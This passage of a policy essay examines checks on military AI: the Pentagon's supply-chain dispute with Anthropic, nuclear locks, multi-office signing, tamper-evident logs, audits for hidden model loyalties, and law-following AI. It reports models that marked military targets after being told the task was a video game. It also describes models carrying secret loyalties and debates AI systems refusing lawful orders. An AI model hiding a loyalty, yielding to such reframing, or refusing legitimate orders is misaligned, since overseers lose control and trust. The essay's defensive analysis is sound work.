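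Congress can also use its control of money. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production through a special budget package, separate from the Pentagon's annual funding. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators want to move nearly $69 billion of the package's requests, including some for autonomous systems, into the annual budget. Lawmakers could then withhold money each year if the Pentagon refused to show them who controls a system. Like withholding money, a smaller sanction in the Senate bill would not require a prosecutor. War on the Rocks reports that it would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

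### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Where the law sets few limits on military AI, the Pentagon and its suppliers have to agree on limits in their contracts. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company later asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

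In February 2026 Anthropic rejected Hegseth's request to remove the two limits, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) recounts. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation barred its products from Pentagon contracts, including those held by other contractors. Officials normally use the label for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

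Anthropic challenged both designations, and the two courts disagreed about what the government had done:

| | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether the law requires hostile intent | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for speaking publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
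| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

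Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent. She had seemed partly sympathetic to the government in Kelly's case, so the disagreement doesn't simply reflect the judges' general views of the administration.

The ruling also shows that judges may be cautious in supervising military AI. The majority resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was involved. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before such an order, but treated the error as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). A legislature that wants courts to enforce limits on military AI should therefore state clearly what happens when officials skip a required step.

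On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in early December. The upheld designation remains in force, while the San Francisco court's injunction blocks the other.

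### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the supply chain risk designation on CNBC in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that a company that forbids weapons development is a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain because that supply chain consists of weapons developers.

The more general democratic case for his position is that voters can't remove a company's directors, who may also know little about the threat a mission is meant to address. If the armed forces depended on a company's models, the company could effectively forbid lawful missions, or favour one party by allowing a president what it had refused his predecessor.

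One argument for letting suppliers refuse is that "all lawful purposes" rules out little, and the government's own lawyers usually decide whether a use is lawful long before any judge does. A company can also resist more easily than a technician, because it can afford years of litigation and nobody can court-martial it. Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public, and the Senate committee then drafted bans that resemble the company's two limits. Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If Anthropic is right, other suppliers may hesitate to refuse even a project they think is illegal.

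The two cases are easier to reconcile if the rules treat declining to sell a service differently from switching it off. The government can buy elsewhere if a company announces beforehand what it won't supply, but a company that disables a system during an operation makes a military decision itself. NSPM-11 is right to forbid that in ordinary circumstances. But Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) explains that the memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets this as targeting companies that repeatedly limit government use. This threat discourages companies from refusing in advance, which is less dangerous than disabling a system during an operation.

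The Pentagon evidently accepts some limits. OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance. It also says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How much these limits restrain the Pentagon depends on who decides whether a particular use breaks them.

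A supplier's written limits can also fail to prevent the uses they prohibit. On 8 October Anthropic announced rules against using Claude to build targeting software. The evaluation firm Vals AI later asked Claude Opus 5.5 to mark military targets in computer-generated battlefield scenes, and the model did so in 71% of responses, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Most of the leading models tested also complied, including some that had first refused but were then told the exercise was a video game. The test did not use classified military systems, so it can't show how those would behave, but it suggests that a company needs to monitor how customers use its models as well as write rules for them.

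Congress is better placed than a supplier to set limits on military AI, because voters elect its members and its rules would apply to every company. A supplier's refusal is most useful as a stopgap that alerts legislators to a missing rule.

### Dividing command, suppliers and inspection

Laws can also prevent a bypass by ensuring that nobody has enough power to carry one out alone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that AI used by the state should not serve partisan interests, that military AI should come from several suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It also proposes that the legislature as well as the executive should have staff who understand the technology.

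The rule about a single person needs careful design, because dividing weapons can make a coup more likely. Suppose one commander controls an entire drone force and there is a 30% chance that he would join a plot. A legislature then divides the force equally between four commanders, who each have the same 30% chance and decide independently. The plotters' prospects depend on how many of the four they need:

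| Commanders the plotters need | Chance that at least that many join |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.8% |

Dividing the force among four commanders raises the risk of a coup from 30% to 76% if a quarter of the force is enough to seize the capital, because the plotters can try four commanders instead of one. Division lowers the risk only if the plotters need at least three of the four. The limit on how much of the force each commander controls should therefore depend on how small a force could carry out a coup.

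Buying from several suppliers has a similar effect. If each has a 5% chance of delivering a model with a secret loyalty, using four instead of one raises the chance of at least one compromised model from 5% to about 19%, but each compromised model would control only part of the force. NSPM-11 also favours using several suppliers, mainly to speed up adoption and avoid dependence on one company. Using several suppliers offers less protection if every model reaches its users through the same platform, such as Maven, because someone who could secretly alter the platform might not need to compromise any of the models.

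Inspectors need access that the people they are inspecting can't withdraw. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in 2025, so a law could send copies of important logs to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and whose head the president cannot lawfully dismiss alone. The office would need staff with security clearances who can interpret the logs. Legislators also have to want to investigate, and members of the president's party often have less reason to. A law that lets the minority members of a defence committee demand records would help when one party controls both the presidency and Congress.

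### Rival armed forces

Many rulers go beyond dividing approvals and inspection and build a second armed force to protect themselves from the army, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. The second force may be a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia outside the army's chain of command.

Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) studies the use of rival armed forces to counterbalance the regular army in 110 countries over fifty years. She finds that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Plotters in the army have to win over or defeat armed men they don't command, which makes it harder to persuade everyone that the coup has already succeeded. But counterbalancing also causes resentment in the regular army, and creating a new rival force can provoke the coup it was supposed to prevent.

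Dividing military power between separate forces can turn a failed coup into a civil war, because each side has its own weapons and command and may prefer to keep fighting. In Sudan, for example, President Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as protection against his own army. The two forces removed him together in 2019 and went to war with each other in April 2023.

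Rival forces with autonomous weapons could be more dangerous still. Officers often hold back during a coup because they don't want to kill colleagues, and a commander who would destroy only the other side's drones might be less reluctant to start fighting. This is speculation, since no two autonomous forces have fought each other in a coup. Many of the countries De Bruin studied also have much weaker civilian institutions than the United States, so her findings can't be used to estimate the odds of an American civil war.

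Counterbalancing, the creation of rival forces to check the army, protects a ruler even when the ruler is the one breaking the law. A drone unit that answers only to a president could stop an army coup, but it could also keep him in office after he loses an election. Requiring several people to approve the use of weapons is safer than creating rival forces, because a legislator or civilian official can block that use by withholding a signature, without having any weapons.

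### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would build and provide autonomous systems for all American forces and join 11 existing combatant commands, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The two officials planning it report directly to Hegseth. Vincent writes that they intend to send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027.

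Congress has only partial control over the plan. The president can establish the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate must confirm the four-star commander, and special powers over budgets and purchasing may need new legislation. Vincent describes the command itself as needing authorisation from Congress. But according to the planners' memo of 30 November, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

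The military's drone programmes are scattered, which wastes effort but means that no single headquarters can alter all of them. If the new command only supplies drones, existing commanders will still decide how to use them, so control over their use will remain divided. If it also runs the software and user accounts for every drone, a few of its staff could change who controls the whole drone force.

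Testing raises a similar problem. The Senate's bill would create a comparable command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. The command would then judge whether the weapons it wanted worked, and its tests probably wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty in them that its senior people wanted to hide. Congress should therefore keep a separate tester and have the results sent to its own committees.

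A statute could also limit how many armed systems any one account can direct and require someone outside the command to approve software updates. If Congress can't pass such a statute, senators could ask the nominee for commander to accept these conditions before they vote to confirm him. That would not need the president's signature, but the promise would bind only that commander, and the president could replace him.

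## Controls built into weapons and AI systems

A commander's promise to limit how many drones one account can direct lasts only as long as that commander stays in the job. Engineers can instead build the limit into the software, which then rejects any account that exceeds it. Nuclear forces have used built-in controls for more than sixty years, and their experience shows how far such controls can replace trust in the people who handle the weapons.

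### Locks, pairs and screening

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until someone enters a code. The unit that holds the weapon receives the code only with permission to use the weapon, so a rogue crew or a thief would have a bomb that doesn't work. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, where both American and allied forces would have used them.

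Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Each person must also know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In Minuteman launch centres, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, at stations too far apart for one person to reach both.

The Pentagon also screens the people who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors and medical staff look for problems such as heavy drinking, mental illness or debt, and commanders can remove someone from nuclear duty. The checks continue throughout the assignment because people can become unreliable after they start.

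These controls restrain the president's subordinates but not the president. Jacobson (2018) wrote in *Q&A* that no cabinet member could curb a president's authority to order a nuclear strike. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) called for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause. General Milley improvised a safeguard in January 2021 in response to the same gap.

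Nuclear forces also try to make sure crews will obey. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes an official measure of how likely crews are to receive a valid launch message and do everything needed to carry it out. A crew member who stops to ask whether the president has a lawful reason, as Major Hering wanted to, would lower that figure. The controls therefore make crews less able to act without an order but not more likely to refuse an unlawful one.

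### Britain's reliance on its officers

Britain considered PALs and decided against them. In 1966 its chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, told the defence secretary that the government needed "ironclad" control of its nuclear weapons. The Royal Navy answered that it would be "invidious to suggest" its officers might defy clear orders. Neither the navy nor the air force installed the locks, according to a BBC Newsnight report reproduced in HarpGamer's *British nukes were protected by bike locks*.

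*British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (Schneier, 2007) quotes an account of how the British air force's nuclear bombs were armed. The person arming the bomb opened a panel with a coin or thumbnail, inserted a bicycle lock key and turned it 90 degrees. The bomb needed no code or second key. Schneier adds that most of the security was procedural, so the lock was not Britain's only protection. The air force withdrew its last nuclear bombs in 1998.

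Citing the same programme, the World Socialist Web Site (2007) reported that British submarines could still launch their missiles without any central control by the government. This made sense because, if a submarine needed a code from London, an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying London first. American submarines also had no comparable lock until the 1990s, so the two countries differed less over submarines than over bombs.

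Britain also avoids relying on one person's discipline. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, describes a "two-man rule" under which the prime minister and a senior deputy both take part in sending a launch instruction. Several officers on the submarine must then act on it.

No British crew is known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authority, which is encouraging but weaker evidence for trusting officers than it seems. According to Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom*, the navy took over the main deterrent in 1968. Even if the chance of an unauthorised launch were 5% each year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the 58 years since. The United States has had no such launch either, so we can't tell from the record which country made the better choice.

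### The disputed code of eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later a scholar of nuclear command, claimed that the Air Force had made the locks on its Minuteman missiles useless. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) describes asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks, which McNamara thought were working. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the codes to zeros because it worried that the locks would delay a launch.

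Blair (2015) gives a more exact version, in which crews until 1977 had to set a panel in the launch centre to eight zeros before they turned their keys, and every crew knew the code. The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair had worked in the launch centres, but he went public decades later, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying his claim. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

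If Blair was right, the organisation that was supposed to use the lock cared more about launching quickly and chose a setting that made the lock useless. The two-person rule still prevented a single officer from launching a missile, but the civilian head of the Pentagon wrongly believed that the lock was working too. An inspector of military AI should therefore test whether people are using a control properly, as well as whether engineers have installed it.

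### Approval by several offices

The closest AI counterpart to a permissive action link (PAL) is a system that refuses a change until several offices have signed it. The request would state exactly what is changing, for example which account will control which drones and for how long. Each office would sign that text with its own secret digital key. The software would check the signatures and reject the request if anyone had altered the text after signing.

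The minister's office, the military command and a body outside the executive could each hold a key. But requiring every office to sign would let any one of them block a lawful change. Suppose each office has a 10% chance of signing an improper change, and a 5% chance of being unavailable or wrongly refusing when a change is lawful. If the offices act independently, the results depend on how many must sign:

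| Signatures needed | Improper change goes through | Lawful change is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One office | 10% | 5% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |

In this invented example, requiring any three of five signatures is better in both respects than relying on one office. The advantage disappears if a president appoints the head of every office, because the offices' decisions are then no longer independent. The control also fails if officials sign without reading. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, warns that oversight designed for human speed fails when AI outpaces the reviewers. Requiring several signatures is therefore more practical for changes to who commands a weapon, which should be rare, than for approving each of a thousand targets.

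### Logs that outsiders can check

Anyone who can edit an ordinary log can falsify it. In a tamper-evident log, the system gives each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone changes an old entry, all the later codes stop matching. The system also sends its latest code to an outside inspector every few minutes, so that a plotter can't recalculate the whole series unnoticed.

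In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose logging the model and version, the instructions it received, the rules it triggered, what people did in response, and the outcome. An inspector would need all of these to tell whether a model ranked a house as a target because of the intelligence or an instruction.

The inspector's copies of the codes can reveal tampering, but they can't recover the missing entries, so he should also keep a full copy of the log. Even a perfect log doesn't cover a conversation in a corridor or a second system not connected to it. The executive could also classify the log, so a statute would have to guarantee the inspector's access.

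### Verified versions of a model

Engineers can program the computer to load a model only if its digital fingerprint matches the approved one, so that the check doesn't depend on maintainers. The check should also cover the model's standing instructions and settings, since someone could change the model's behaviour by altering these alone.

The key that approves new versions of an AI model is as sensitive as a launch code, because a supplier that holds it alone can change how a weapon behaves. Wei and Shu want the state to decide when to upgrade and to be able to return to an earlier version, since even a well-meant update can change which requests a model refuses. They also want the state, rather than the supplier, to set the limits on a model's use and approve any action based on its output. In their design, a model's output can never directly trigger the use of force.

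Their proposal is conceptual, and nobody else can test their system because they keep its inner workings secret. The proposal also treats the state as a single actor. Giving the state full control would help a president who is bypassing the law, unless the legislature or another independent body holds some of the keys.

A matching fingerprint proves that the model is the one officials approved, but they may have been wrong to approve it. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, recommends approving models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe for government use in general. The computer could then block a model approved for summarising reports from choosing targets. This would prevent some misuse, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden loyalty that the model already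 had when officials approved it.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

An auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs access to the model, its training data and the records of who changed its training, because tests of the finished model alone may miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that graded its answers. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its inner workings and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

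This supports giving auditors full access, although the test involved only four teams and one model. The teams also knew there was probably something to find. A conspirator would try harder to hide a loyalty than these researchers did, and an auditor who doesn't find one can't be sure the model has none.

A company that pays for the audit and can choose another auditor next year has some influence over the result. It would be safer for a legislature's audit office to select the auditors, pay them and receive their findings directly. The auditors would also need a standard for whether a model passes. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) observes that legislatures, rulemaking bodies and civil society have yet to agree on an acceptable level of risk from AI. Without such a standard, a ministry that wants a model quickly can declare almost any result good enough.

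### AI systems designed to follow the law

The controls described so far restrict who can use or alter a system, but an authorised user could still give it an unlawful order. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse orders that would break the law, whoever gives them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever they work for and indifferent to the law.

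O'Keefe and his colleagues argue that the law deters a human subordinate partly by threatening to punish him, but nobody can send an AI system to prison. If AI replaces the subordinate, the law can threaten only the person giving the orders, who may control the prosecutors. They therefore want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and are particularly concerned about agents that do government work.

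A law-following system would have some advantages over the technician who has an hour to move control of twelve drones. It has no career for a colonel to threaten, and it could check every register within seconds. But like the technician, it would have no information that the colonel intends to use the drones against parliament, because registers that are all in order wouldn't show this.

Orders whose legality is disputed are even harder to handle. A system that always accepts the government lawyers' opinion that an order is lawful gives no protection against a president who chooses compliant lawyers, but one that rejects their opinion takes on the role of a court without being appointed to it. A more defensible design would refuse only what a statute or a court has clearly forbidden, and refer doubtful orders to a named person outside the chain of command.

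### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model Claude that includes a duty to refuse. The document describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants the model to have, and the company uses it in training. Briefly's *How much control should the US government have over AI* quotes the constitution's aim of avoiding catastrophes in which a group uses AI to "illegitimately and non-collaboratively seize power".

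Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the model with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It says that Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Its reasoning, like Forethought's, is that people trying to seize power could use AI to do work that once required other people's cooperation. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power is being gained through a fair process, whether it is subject to checks such as elections, courts or a free press, and whether those seeking it are acting openly.

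The text also limits how Claude may resist. Claude may openly decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not deceive people or sabotage their work. A soldier who refuses an order differs in the same way from one who secretly disables the unit's vehicles.

It is unclear whether military versions of Claude follow the same constitution. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In 2025 Anthropic announced versions for national-security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. The change has an ordinary purpose, since an intelligence analyst can't use a model that refuses to read secret documents. But public accounts don't establish what the model used through Maven would have done if someone had asked it to help with a coup.

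Training a model on a document doesn't guarantee that it will behave as the document describes. The comparison with soldiers is also limited, because soldiers may judge the same order differently, whereas copies of one model will probably all make the same judgement, leaving none to disagree if it is wrong.

### Lipsky's case for aligning both the military and its AI

Theo Lipsky, an Army officer who teaches at West Point, argued in War on the Rocks in November 2026 that a state now has two alignment problems. It must keep its armed forces loyal to constitutional authority and keep their AI systems working towards human aims. According to an Arabic summary by Lebanon24, he considers this the greatest challenge to American civil-military relations since the atomic bomb.

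Drawing on Huntington and Feaver, Lipsky sees several similarities between an army and an AI system. Both could do great harm to society, need some independence to do their jobs, and are difficult for outsiders to monitor. Civilians also have to judge them largely by how they perform in training, which may differ from how they perform in war.

He thinks Claude's constitution is a poor substitute for a political one because it consists mostly of values, whereas the American Constitution also has firm rules about who may decide what. This seems right. Claude's constitution sets out how far the model should trust Anthropic, the businesses that use it and individual users, but that is very different from dividing power among a president, a legislature and courts.

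Lipsky suggests that the Pentagon could write clear operating instructions, based on the Constitution, the law and military policy, and build them into the AI systems it uses. A more ambitious option is for military experts and AI companies to write a code of conduct for military systems and use it when they train specialised models.

Written instructions would be easier for Congress to read and for engineers to correct, but also easier for a faction to change. A code that shapes a model during training is harder to remove quickly, but it is also harder to inspect and gives more power to those who train the model. In either case, the offices that approve changes to a weapon's command should also have to approve changes to the instructions or code.

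Unlike many writers on military AI, Lipsky also considers misuse by civilian leaders. He cites the debate in Congress after the Second World War over whether soldiers or civilians should manage nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission and a congressional oversight body. He suggests a similar body for military AI, either a select committee of Congress or a joint committee of government agencies, with a limited life so that it doesn't develop permanent interests of its own. Only the congressional version would be independent of a president who was misusing the systems.

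### The objection that a system may refuse lawful orders

A machine that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one by mistake. Suppose a general mutinies and marches on the capital, and the elected government orders its drones to stop him. A model that has learned to treat the domestic use of force as suspect might refuse, which would help the coup succeed. Rival countries might not accept this risk. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that the Chinese military has been looking to use language models throughout its command and intelligence systems.

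The objection is stronger when a company chose the model's limits. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* argues that voters can't hold a company's executive to account, and Fox News' *Pentagon’s AI battle will help decide who controls our most powerful military tech* agrees that no company should have a veto over national defence. But the Fox News article also supports keeping a person involved in decisions to kill and opposes using AI to extend surveillance of Americans, which is close to what Anthropic asked for in its dispute with the Pentagon. This implies that the limits can be right even if a company shouldn't be the one to impose them.

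A system would still make mistakes if a legislature wrote the limits, but the cost of a mistake depends on the task. Let q be the chance that an order is unlawful, L the harm from blocking a lawful order and H the harm from carrying out an unlawful one. Refusing does less harm on average when

q > L / (L + H)

Blocking a lawful order to shoot down a missile approaching a ship could kill the crew. If blocking that order would do 50 times as much harm as obeying an unlawful one, the system should refuse only if it is more than 98% sure that the order is unlawful. Delaying an order to track a politician's movements by a few hours usually does little damage. If obeying an unlawful tracking order would do four times as much harm as blocking a lawful one, the threshold falls to 20%. These ratios are invented, but they suggest that a defensive weapon should almost never refuse, while a domestic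 surveillance system should refuse much more readily.

A system could also hold a doubtful order and send it to a person with the authority to confirm it, rather than refuse it outright. If the system still declined, the government could give the job to human crews, who could judge the order for themselves. The system's refusal would restore some of the need for human cooperation that automation had removed. This fallback depends on armed forces keeping enough trained crews to take over.

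Engineers could sometimes remove the need for an AI system to judge whether an order is lawful by building it to do only one thing. A navigation program with no access to personal records, for example, can't identify the president's opponents even if ordered to.

Another criticism of building refusals into AI is that governments can remove them. Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, notes that the Trump administration threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He concludes that nobody can rely on companies to build ethical systems, because even democracies can seize what they make. The threat in NSPM-11 to end contracts creates similar pressure. Salvaggio's conclusion goes too far, since a government needs engineers and time to retrain a model, and someone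 may report it. But a built-in refusal is weak protection if the executive alone can remove it.

### The people who set, keep and audit the controls

Each of these controls depends on a few people, such as officials who hold the signing keys, inspectors who read the logs and engineers who write the refusal rules. A pledge from them is more valuable than one from most operators, because one of them can often single-handedly stop an attempt to bypass the control.

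The dispute over the eight zeros suggests that a control may fail because people find it inconvenient, even if no one plots against it. A key holder could therefore promise, "I will not share my key, sign a change I have not read, or keep a standing signature for others to use." An auditor could promise to send the full findings to the legislature and to report any attempt to narrow the audit. These promises name specific acts, as did the wordings that worked best in the honesty experiments, and other people can check whether most of them are kept.

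The controls also make the promises easier to keep, because a key holder who refuses a colonel's request to sign can point out that the system would record the signature. A president can still replace key holders with loyalists, so different bodies should appoint them for staggered fixed terms.

Regular tests would show whether the key holders are keeping their word. Nuclear forces already test whether crews will carry out valid orders. An inspector could also test whether key holders reject invalid ones by occasionally sending them a harmless but improper request without warning. If three of the five sign it, the inspector knows that the lock does not stop improper requests.
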